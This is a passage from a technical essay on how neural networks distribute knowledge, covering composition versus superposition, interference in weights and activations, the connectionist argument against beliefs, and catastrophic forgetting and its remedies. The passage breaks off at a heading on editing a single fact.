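| Semi-distributed (a six-unit version) | 6 | A and B for green, D and E for square | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | An arbitrary combination | 1,882 |

The local code is wasteful, but it lets a later unit select any set, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code, a single threshold unit cannot make that selection, because it is in effect the exclusive-or problem. Hinton and colleagues faced the same problem in a tiny language where "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not, and they solved it by adding units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le".

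A researcher could find a direction for "green" even in the local code by adding up the four units for green objects. Olah doubts that this code should count as having a "green" feature. The doubt is reasonable because nothing in the code itself groups those four units.

Olah thinks the four codes, which look like points on a scale from local to distributed, combine two different strategies. Composition represents an object by separate features that keep their meaning in other objects, as in the semi-local code. In superposition, items share units without sharing a meaning, so the network can represent more items than it has units, as in the highly distributed code. Spratling had similarly complained in *Local versus distributed* (2005) that the two traditional terms describe neural codes poorly.

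The semi-distributed code mixes the strategies. It keeps colour and shape independent, but the four colours share three units. Green might be A and B, black A and C, white B and C, and red all three. A later unit can select as many sets as with the eight-unit code, so using fewer units loses nothing when objects appear one at a time. But a green object and a black one together switch on A, B and C, which is the pattern for red. The eight-unit code would show that green and black were both present, though not which shape had which colour.

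### Why the two strategies compete

Olah explains this tradeoff by counting patterns. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent about 2ᵐ features.

Between these extremes, the limit depends on how many features can occur together. Twenty units have 1,048,576 patterns, which is enough for 20 features if any combination can occur, 184 if at most three occur at a time, and 1,447 if at most two do. If at most one occurs at a time, there are enough patterns for 1,048,575 features, plus one to represent the absence of all of them. When features rarely occur together, some patterns are therefore unused, and a network can use them to represent additional features.

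The argument gives an upper limit. It shows that there are enough patterns for each item to have its own, but not that another layer could easily read them. Olah notes that retrieving items from the densest codes requires a nonlinear step. The argument also assumes that units have a limited number of values. Hinton and colleagues had likewise ruled out units of unlimited precision, because a single one could carry an infinite amount of information. Activations in real networks have many possible values but not infinitely many, so the trade-off still holds, although the exact numbers change.

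You can't tell which strategy a network uses from the number of units alone. In the four-unit code, the first two units could represent colour and the last two shape. A single later unit could then select any one colour or any one shape, so the code would effectively be semi-distributed. If the sixteen patterns were instead assigned to the sixteen objects at random, most colours could not be selected by a single later unit. Both versions use four units and the same sixteen patterns, but only the first has parts that correspond to colour and shape.

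### What the PDP authors meant

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart used both strategies in one chapter without separating them. The ape example is composition, because the shared units mean "ape" in every pattern that includes them. Superposition appears in a network that links spellings to meanings. Each unit in its middle layer turns on for a whole set of words, such as all four-letter words with a certain first letter, and supports every semantic feature that any word in the set has. A semantic feature turns on only if every active middle unit supports it. If each word belongs to u sets, each set has w words, and a proportion p of all words have a given feature, that feature turns on for a word that lacks it with probability

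f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ.

With u = 20, w = 40 and p = 0.01, the probability is about 2 in ten billion, even though the middle layer has only half as many units as there are words. With p = 0.2, it exceeds 99%. The scheme works only when each meaning uses a small fraction of the available features, which is essentially the condition Olah's argument requires.

Olah points out that people often credit distributed representations with both generalising to distant cases and representing more features than there are units. He attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition. Coarse coding is consistent with this account. It saves units and also generalises, but what a network learns about one position carries over only to nearby positions. With composition, what a network learns about green squares can carry over to a green triangle it was not trained on.

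For other members of the group, the answer depends on whether one looks at activations or weights. In Rumelhart and McClelland's rose-and-steak network, the superposition is in the weights. Smolensky's best-known example involves a loose kind of composition. Stich describes it as a network that represents situations involving coffee but has no single pattern for coffee, because the pattern depends on the situation. The philosophers Van Gelder and Clark both chose superposition as the distinguishing feature. Olah says that people in machine learning often use "distributed representation" to mean composition. He cites 2013 work by Tomas Mikolov, who found consistent directions for properties such as gender and plural in the word vectors that networks learn.

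### A rotated local code

The definitions disagree about whether rotating a local code makes it distributed. With two units, a local code can represent one item as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by the same angle can give (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so that both units take part in representing both items. The rotated code is extended, and it is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition. By van Gelder's criterion, it is superposed if the resources are units, but not if they are directions, because each item still has its own direction. Haugeland's criterion does not distinguish the two codes, since they represent the same things.

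Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed". The two rotated vectors are still perpendicular, since their dot product is (0.6)(−0.8) + (0.8)(0.6) = 0. A later unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) responds to the first item with 1 and to the second with 0, as a unit with weights (1, 0) did before the rotation. If both items are present, the vector is their sum, (−0.2, 1.4), and the same weights still give 1. Someone who found these two units in a trained network would see each respond to both items and might conclude that the items were inseparable, although a change of axes would separate them completely.

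The rotation does matter if the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit. Many networks replace negative activations with zero. This does not change the local code, but it changes the second rotated vector to (0, 0.6), whose dot product with the first is 0.48, so the items now interfere. Such a network can avoid this interference by aligning items with units, but it does not have to do so everywhere.

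Rotating the axes can stop features from sharing neurons only if the features' directions are perpendicular. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap whatever axes one chooses.

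## Knowledge superposed in weights and features superposed in activations

"Superposition" can refer to how a network stores knowledge in its weights between inputs or to how it represents features in its activations while processing an input. In the rose-and-steak network, two associations share sixteen weights, although the units carry only one pattern at a time. In a layer with more features than dimensions, the directions for the features overlap. The two kinds of superposition are easy to confuse because both cause interference that a dot product measures.

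### Storing associations by adding weights

The rose-and-steak network is a linear associator, which links input vectors to output vectors without hidden units or thresholds. For a single pair, with input p and output t, the table of weights is the outer product tpᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is tᵢpⱼ, the weight from input unit j to output unit i. To store k pairs, one adds their tables:

W = t₁p₁ᵀ + t₂p₂ᵀ + … + tₖpₖᵀ.

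When p₁ comes in, each table returns its own output, multiplied by the dot product of its own input with p₁. If all the inputs have length one, then p₁ · p₁ = 1 and

Wp₁ = t₁ + (p₂ · p₁)t₂ + … + (pₖ · p₁)tₖ.

The network therefore gives the right output plus interference, which is the sum of all the other stored outputs, each scaled by how much its input overlaps with p₁.

Halving the sight vectors of the rose and the steak gives them length one: (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is zero, so each produces exactly the right smell. Suppose the network also has to store a lemon, whose sight vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with each of the other two is 0.5. The table shows two of the smell units after adding the lemon's weights.

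| Sight | Second smell unit: target | Output | Third smell unit: target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Steak | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Lemon | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The rose now gives the second unit −1 + (0.5)(+1) = −0.5, which still has the right sign. The lemon gives the third unit −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so that part of its smell is lost. At the second unit, the lemon's two errors happen to cancel.

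Larger networks have less interference because unrelated patterns overlap less. If a network with 1,000 input units stores 101 random patterns of plus and minus ones, scaled to length one, the interference at each output unit has a typical size of 0.32, compared with 1 for the right answer. A unit's output has the wrong sign about once in 1,300 cases.

Error correction can do better than adding tables. The delta rule, a continuous version of Rosenblatt's procedure, finds weights that recall every pair exactly after repeated training, if such weights exist. For the second smell unit, training from zero leads to the weights (0, 2, 0, 0), which give −1 for the rose and +1 for the steak and the lemon.

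Each correction adds some multiple of the current sight to the unit's weights. The only combination of the three sights that gives (0, 2, 0, 0) is −2 times the rose plus 2 times the lemon, so the corrections from the steak trials must add up to zero, even though the unit recalls the steak perfectly. Each item makes an identifiable contribution to the weights when one simply adds tables, but after error correction its contribution depends on what else the network has learned and can be zero.

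### A memory model with one set of weights

*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) used the delta rule to model human memory. Psychologists disagreed about whether someone who has seen many dogs stores a summary of the typical dog or only the separate experiences. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that every experience changes the same weights, and that the accumulated changes act like a summary while preserving some of the details.

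In their model, every unit in a module connects to every other unit. Each unit receives external input from outside the module and internal input from the other units. The activations settle over 50 cycles, and then each weight changes in proportion to

(external input − internal input to the receiving unit) × (activation of the sending unit).

This brings the internal input closer to the external input, so the connections can restore the rest of a familiar pattern when only part of it comes in. In several of the simulations, most of each change then fades, leaving a small permanent trace.

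In one simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart used 16 units for a dog's appearance and 8 for its name. They presented 50 dogs, once each. Each dog had a new random name and a copy of the same prototype appearance, with a 20% chance of each visual value being reversed. Afterwards the network responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distorted copy, but it had learned no name for the prototype.

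Another simulation stored patterns for dogs, cats and bagels in the same weights. The prototypes for dog and cat had a correlation of 0.5, and the bagel prototype was orthogonal to both. After 50 distorted examples of each, the network retrieved the right appearance from every name and the right name from every appearance, with no sign errors. When cued with a part of the appearance that dogs and cats share, it produced a blend of the two.

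A network can learn specific individuals as well as the prototype of their category. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on many different dogs all called "dog" and on two that appeared repeatedly, Rover and Fido. Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in only one value out of 16. The network still retrieved the right appearance for each of the three names, and the right name for each appearance, because the weights from that value to the units that distinguish Rover's name became strong.

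The model also reproduced results from the psychologist Whittlesea, who had people copy strings of letters and later identify strings that flashed briefly on a screen. In one experiment, the practice strings all differed from a prototype by one letter. Practice raised the probability of identifying a letter by 0.27 for those strings, by 0.16 for new strings equally close to the prototype, and by 0.03 for strings unlike it. The model's corresponding changes, scaled for easy comparison, were 0.24, 0.15 and −0.05. Across seven experiments, whenever people did better on one kind of string than another, the model did too.

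These simulations show that superposed storage can hold general and specific information together, but they are weaker evidence that people store information this way. McClelland and Rumelhart concede that in most of their simulations, a rival model that stores each experience separately and combines them only at recall makes the same predictions. Since behaviour alone is often not enough to tell whether a system's storage is superposed, determining this requires examining the storage itself.

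### More features than dimensions

In AI research, "superposition" now usually means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a sense that comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Connectionists had already used the word more loosely for activations. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues quote Smolensky's 1990 definition, on which a representation is superpositional if the pattern for several propositions together is the sum of their separate patterns. They found that a vision network's activation vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is roughly the sum of its vectors for the two alone. But a layer can satisfy Smolensky's definition even if its directions are perpendicular and don't interfere.

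Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever produce overlapping directions. Their network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a smaller hidden layer, h, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that represents feature i. The reconstruction takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, adds a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, in which a number Iᵢ sets the importance of each feature:

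L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

Suppose two equally important features have to share one hidden unit. Without ReLU, the loss behaves like

(1 − |W₁|²)² + (1 − |W₂|²)² + 2(W₁ · W₂)².

Ignoring the second feature gives an error of 1. Representing both, with weights +1 and −1, gives an error of 2, because each feature then produces a false −1 in the other's output. Representing more features than it has dimensions therefore never reduces a purely linear network's error. ReLU turns the false −1 into zero, so this error disappears whenever only one feature is active. If both are fully active, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both.

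Sparsity determines how often such collisions happen. With five features, two or more are active at once in 81% of inputs at 50% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90% sparsity. A network with two hidden units trained on dense inputs represents only the two most important of the five features, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represents all five, in a pentagon.

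Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. Directions of length one therefore have dot products of cos 72° ≈ 0.309 and cos 144° ≈ −0.809. If the first feature alone is fully active, the five scores around the pentagon are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

ReLU removes the two negative scores. A bias of −0.309 would remove the other two errors, but it would also reduce the correct score to 0.691. Longer direction vectors can restore the correct score. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the reconstruction is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

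With those settings, the filtering also reduces a feature at half strength to 0.276 and removes any feature below 0.309. The errors can be larger when two features are active. If the first and third features are both fully active, their scores fall below the bias and become zero, while the second feature, which is absent, comes out as 0.447. The semi-distributed colour code had the same fault, because green and black together produced the pattern for red.

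In larger versions, with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the directions again formed regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their simple set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

A layer with many dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. But if each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, the maximum number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, because adding features also increases the number active at once. The limit is higher when features are sparser, and many features of language are very sparse. A feature for references to Martin Luther King, for example, would be inactive on most words in a text.

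The evidence that ordinary networks use superposition was less direct. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated properties, which could be explained by either superposition or a rotated local code. Distinguishing the two requires counting the features and checking whether they outnumber the dimensions.

### Neither kind implies the other

Weights can be shared without features being superposed, and features can be superposed without weights being shared.

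| | Separate feature directions | Overlapping feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | The Jets and Sharks model | The pentagon network |
| Shared weights | The rose-and-steak network | A layer that rotates the pentagon |

In the Jets and Sharks model, each man has his own unit, and the connections from it to his properties encode information only about him. The rose and the steak share weights, but the patterns that represent the sight of each are perpendicular. In the pentagon network, five features share two hidden units, but each of the ten weights in W is used for only one feature, because column i contains only the direction for feature i.

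To get both kinds at once, suppose another layer has to turn each feature of the pentagon into the next one round, so that the first feature activates the second, the second activates the third, and so on. Four weights are enough:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.309 | −0.951 |
| To unit 2 | 0.951 | 0.309 |

These weights rotate every activation vector by 72°, which carries out all five associations exactly. A linear associator sums the five outer products and gets 2.5 times these weights, so each output has the right direction but 2.5 times the right length. Because the pentagon is symmetric, interference between the associations changes only the output's length.

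The sharing in the rose-and-steak network is shallower, because the associations only appear to share weights on the axes we used. If we instead describe the inputs by how much of the rose's sight and how much of the steak's they contain, and the outputs by how much of each smell, then one weight links rose to rose, another links steak to steak, and the weights between rose and steak are zero. No change of axes can give each association in the rotation its own weight, because it has five associations and only four weights.

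### Interference between features in the weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) makes the general claim that if two layers both have superposed features, the weights between those features are superposed too. It describes a network by its virtual weights, which connect features instead of units. A virtual weight measures how strongly activity along one feature's direction contributes to another feature's score through the real weights between them.

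In the pentagon network, the virtual weight between features i and j is Wᵢ · Wⱼ. A network with enough room to copy each feature separately would have a virtual weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 for the twenty connections between different features. If each feature's direction has length one, the pentagon network instead has ten of these connections at 0.309 and ten at −0.809. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights. They are the same dot products that scaled the wrong answers in the linear associator. They affect the network's output, but they exist only because the network lacks room to represent the features separately.

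Olah and colleagues trained two networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units from different random starting points. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, whereas the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights covered much the same range of sizes, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

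An appendix raises a problem for attempts to divide weights into parts. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single unit, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but a linear associator would add a separate contribution for each feature and get 4. In this case one could call the single weight a mechanism for doubling any input. Olah and colleagues think that description becomes less natural when features share only some of their weights, and they doubt that the weights of a compressed network are generally a sum of contributions from the circuits it implements. The steak example, in which the corrections cancelled out, also supports this doubt, because once weights have adjusted to several items together, the history of training need not yield a separate piece for each.

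In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model represents 4,096 tokens in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. Because the tokens are known in advance, the direct connections from input tokens to predictions can be tested for interference without first finding the right features.

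One of these connections starts from the token "IN". Its largest virtual weight favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The model usually predicts something else because other contributions outweigh this one, but any effect the connection does have makes the prediction worse. This is good evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model, not only in networks built to produce them.

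Writing out the connections between tokens, positions and learned features gives about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the model's predictions and removed the 70% with the least effect. This raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (units of information), from about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights improved predictions at least slightly on average, which leaves tens of millions of connections to interpret. Removing the interference makes some connections easier to understand, but it does not yet reduce even this tiny model to a short list of parts. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would give a sparser description.

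### Which kind of superposition is in dispute

The PDP group's claim about stored knowledge was about weights. Rogers and McClelland add that the weight changes left by other experiences influence how any one experience is recalled. The group knew that items active at the same time could interfere with each other, as nearby dots do in a coarse code. But its argument for superposed storage did not require a layer to represent more features than it had dimensions, and no layer in the rose-and-steak network does so.

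Dictionary learning starts from activations and usually uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. If it finds the right ones, it resolves feature superposition for that layer, but it does not assign the weights to separate items of knowledge. Someone who knew all five directions in the rotating pentagon could write down its 25 virtual weights and pick out the five that carry the associations. But the network has only four real weights, and changing any one of them would disturb at least four of the five associations.

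## Whether one item of knowledge can be added or removed alone

A stored item is functionally discrete if one can add, remove or use it separately from the others. An entry in a printed telephone directory is discrete in all three ways. Crossing out one number leaves the others legible, and a caller who looks up a number doesn't use the others. The definition concerns what happens when someone changes or uses an item, not where the item is stored. For example, subtracting the steak's table from the rose-and-steak network changes all sixteen weights but removes only what the network stored about the steak.

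### An argument against beliefs

Everyday talk about belief seems to assume functional discreteness. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if networks with distributed storage are the right model of human memory, people have no beliefs. The argument has three premises:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and that cause other beliefs and actions.
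2. A network that stores its knowledge in a widely distributed form contains no such states.
3. If the best theory of memory contains nothing close to what common sense means by a belief, then beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only where he put his car keys. Beliefs also seem to act separately. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

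The second premise covers only networks whose hidden units have no obvious meaning of their own and that are proposed as alternatives to other psychological theories. A network that merely implemented a symbolic system is excluded because that system could contain the beliefs.

The third premise is the vaguest, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Astronomers before Copernicus misunderstood planets that did exist, whereas chemists who gave up the theory of phlogiston concluded that there was no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two cases and that the verdict on beliefs is a judgement call. They also defend only the conditional claim, so a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

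### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

To illustrate the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether sixteen propositions were true. Half of the input units encoded the subject (dogs, cats or fish) and half encoded the predicate. Ten propositions were true, such as "dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

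A single threshold unit could not do this, just as it could not compute exclusive-or. Dogs have legs but no fins, and fish have fins but no legs, so "dogs" would have to add more to the weighted sum than "fish" for legs and less for fins. The network therefore has to combine subject and predicate in its hidden layer, where all sixteen propositions share four units.

Each judgement draws on many of the network's 68 weights and five biases, and each of these helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that one cannot sensibly ask whether the stored proposition "dogs have fur" played a part in a particular judgement. They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. In a symbolic model with a node for each proposition, the new proposition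 would add only one node and its links.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Backpropagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions could also have different weights throughout. The differences also don't show whether learning about fish eggs could make a network get any of the earlier propositions wrong. A more informative test would be to teach the first network the seventeenth proposition alone and count how many of the first sixteen it still gets right.

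Even counting the stored items is difficult, since the first network correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales" without training on either. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, observes that human beliefs do not come and go strictly one at a time either. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that they unplugged something. A fair test of discreteness must therefore let an item's consequences change with it and check for damage to unrelated items.

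### Replies to the argument

Some critics looked for discrete items of knowledge in the hidden layer, where each proposition produces its own activation vector. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation vectors. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation vector at a time and loses it when the next input arrives. This reply seems right, so the argument has to be about weights.

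Other critics identified a belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain activation vector. A network can be disposed to respond to "dogs have fur" while it processes something else, just as sugar is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last but denied that they are separate causes. The dispositions all depend on the same weights, so nothing in the network would make it true that Clouseau used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel.

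Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, built a network as a counterexample to the assumption behind this reply. They took the assumption to be that if the connections encoding one item are active, every other item encoded in those connections is active too. The rose-and-steak network also shows how the assumption can fail. When the rose appears, the weights in the steak's table carry signals too, but their contributions cancel out at each smell unit because the two sights are perpendicular, so the output is the same as it would be without them. If the network also stores the lemon, whose sight overlaps with the rose's, the lemon's contributions do not cancel, so an item in such a network can be in use to a greater or lesser degree.

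One could object that the tables, though discrete, are only a way of dividing up the weights, and that the connections, which are real parts, are not discrete. How strong this objection is depends on whether vectors of weights that overlap completely can count as parts. The example is also favourable because it has no hidden layer and we know which tables went into it. It refutes the general assumption, but it does not show that the network trained on sixteen propositions holds them discretely. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their network might encode propositions discretely in some hidden way, and that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

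Egan accepts that the network has no discrete structures but denies that this gives us reason to doubt that beliefs exist. She argues that a state can have its own distinct effects even if a more basic science does not treat what realises it as a single unit. Her example, the gene for sickle cell anaemia, is a poor one because biochemists traced the disease to a change in a single amino acid in the 1950s. She adds that children can attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven without any view about how the brain stores them. The common-sense idea of belief would then require only that beliefs have causes and effects, not that they are stored in a particular way.

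This is the best defence of belief, but it separates the question of whether a system has beliefs from the question of whether it has separable parts. If Egan is right, a person whose brain worked like the sixteen-proposition network could believe that dogs have fur, and we would still not know whether the network had separable parts. The point also applies to current AI research. Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* describes a 2025 proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers to interpret artificial networks in terms of beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. On Egan's view, this project could succeed even if no one found a component for each belief.

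### Learning the twos after the ones

Psychologists had already begun to test what happens when a trained network learns something new. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught simple addition to a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989, *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*). They trained it first on sums that involve a 1, such as 1 + 3, until it made no errors, and then only on sums that involve a 2.

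After one pass through the twos, the network got 57% of the ones right, and after two passes 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the figure fell to 20% within five passes and to 1% after five more, and that no correct answers remained after fifteen passes. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. The network had enough capacity for all the sums, since it learned them easily when they came in a mixed order.

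People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs slowly as they learned the new ones.

The way the network encoded numbers made the task especially hard. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of twelve, and the next digit switched on the same pattern moved along by one. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore share five of their six active digit units, although the answers differ. For a single linear unit, correcting an error e on a new input p changes the output for an old input q by

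e(p · q)/(p · p).

For these two sums the fraction is at least five-sixths, so almost all of the correction for 2 + 3 carries over to 1 + 3, where it is wrong. A network with hidden units can learn to tell the sums apart, but it starts with this disadvantage.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in a different task. The networks learned to reproduce each input at the output after passing it through a hidden layer. Ratcliff trained them on items in sequence, then tested whether they could distinguish those items from new ones. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and more learning sometimes made them worse at telling old items from new. French's review describes a related failure that is the reverse of forgetting. A network that learns to copy its input too well will copy anything, so it appears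 to recognise items it has not seen before.

### Overlap in the hidden layer

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, traced catastrophic forgetting to overlap between hidden-layer patterns. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging the results. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Overlap matters because backpropagation changes the weights leaving a hidden unit in proportion to that unit's activation. If a hidden unit is off for the new item, its outgoing weights don't change, which protects any old item that relies on them.

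Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, attributes nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first simulations to overlap between the hidden units that different patterns activate. Sharing as few as two active hidden units could make a network forget the earlier pattern almost completely. Murre also found that enlarging the hidden layer from five units to twenty did not reduce the interference. About half of the hidden units are active for any input, so two patterns are more likely to share at least two active units in a larger layer. The probability is 50% if each pattern activates a random three of six units, and 99.95% if each activates a random ten of twenty.

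If instead each pattern switched on only two of the twenty units, two patterns would share both units about once in 190 cases. French's remedy, activation sharpening, pushes a network towards patterns with few active units. At each training step, it slightly raises the activation of the most active hidden units and lowers the others. With a sharpening factor of 0.2, for example, 0.6 rises to 0.68 and 0.5 falls to 0.4. It then adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to make the change last.

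French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations, then a twelfth, and French recorded how much retraining one of the old associations needed.

| Hidden units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

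French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every item a different combination. With eight units, there are only eight ways to choose one unit but 28 ways to choose two, so twelve associations require sharpening two. Relearning was also fastest with two. The network still did badly on the old associations when French first retested it, but sharpening helped it relearn them faster.

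French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise, since generalisation depends on items sharing units. But a network may not always have to generalise less in order to forget less. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a later technique of French's that also reduced forgetting significantly. It pushes the hidden pattern for each new item away from the previous item's pattern while keeping both spread over many units. As with the rotated local code, items can be separated without giving each its own units.

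### Other remedies

Rehearsal means training on old items along with new ones. Murre trained small networks on ten random patterns, one at a time, and afterwards they reproduced the patterns worse than an untrained network would. Training each new pattern together with three or four randomly chosen old ones removed most of the interference. Rehearsing only the most recent patterns helped much less.

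Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that rehearsal can work without the old items. He fed random inputs to the trained network and recorded its outputs. He then mixed these input–output pairs with the new material, so that the network had to preserve its old behaviour in general. French reports in a review that this reduces forgetting considerably, though less than rehearsing the real items does.

In the same year, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain uses two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and trains the neocortex, which learns the general structure of experience slowly. French and others later built pairs of networks that exchange information by Robins's method and forget gradually. French added that two systems may not be the only solution.

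Modular networks keep new learning from changing old weights. Bechtel notes that the network of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, which assigned the location and identity of letters to different modules, also avoided catastrophic interference.

Another approach penalises changes to weights that old tasks depend on. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

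new error + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a linear unit has weights (1, 0) and has learned to give 1 for the input (1, 0). It now has to give 3 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary error correction changes both weights equally and reaches (2, 1), so the old output becomes 2. The old task depends only on the first weight, so a strong penalty protects it, and training reaches (1, 2), which gets both inputs right. If another old item had needed the second weight to stay at zero, no setting of the two weights would have satisfied all three.

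Modules and weight penalties make a network more likely to store new items in different places from old ones. Rehearsal instead adjusts the shared weights to find one setting that suits every item. A network that learns without forgetting may therefore have stored its knowledge either in separate places or across the same weights.

### Erased knowledge and lost access

A network that gives wrong answers about old material may still retain something of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the addition experiment with separate sets of sixteen ones and sixteen twos. The average number of correct ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. In a second experiment, the network trained for 40 passes on the ones and then 40 on the twos, and got 12.5% of the ones right. After five more passes, on the ones together with a new set, the threes, it got 97.5% of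 the ones right.

That recovery is weak evidence of retained learning, because over those five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, which it had not seen before. The first 25 passes as a whole are better evidence, because the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A network trained on both sets from the start showed no such difference, so the ones were not simply easier, and some of the original learning must have survived training on the twos.

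Other cases look more like erasure. French's review reports that later work found networks that forgot more completely. It also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had made the earlier change, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

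Faster relearning shows that something survived, but not whether individual facts did. A better test is to retrain the network on some of the old items and check the others. Suppose learning a new task has only raised the bias of an output unit by 3. Every old answer is now wrong, but retraining on one old item corrects the bias and restores them all. If the old items are arbitrary, such as birthdays, the others cannot be inferred from the retrained ones, so the network must have retained them.

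Junhao Zheng and colleagues studied this question in language models using invented biographies (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025). They concluded that much of the sudden drop in performance on earlier tasks when a new task begins occurs because training disrupts how the model applies its knowledge to those tasks, while the knowledge itself remains. Counting wrong answers after training can therefore overstate how much stored items interfere with each other. The items may share little more than the final steps that turn knowledge into answers.

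### Editing a single fact

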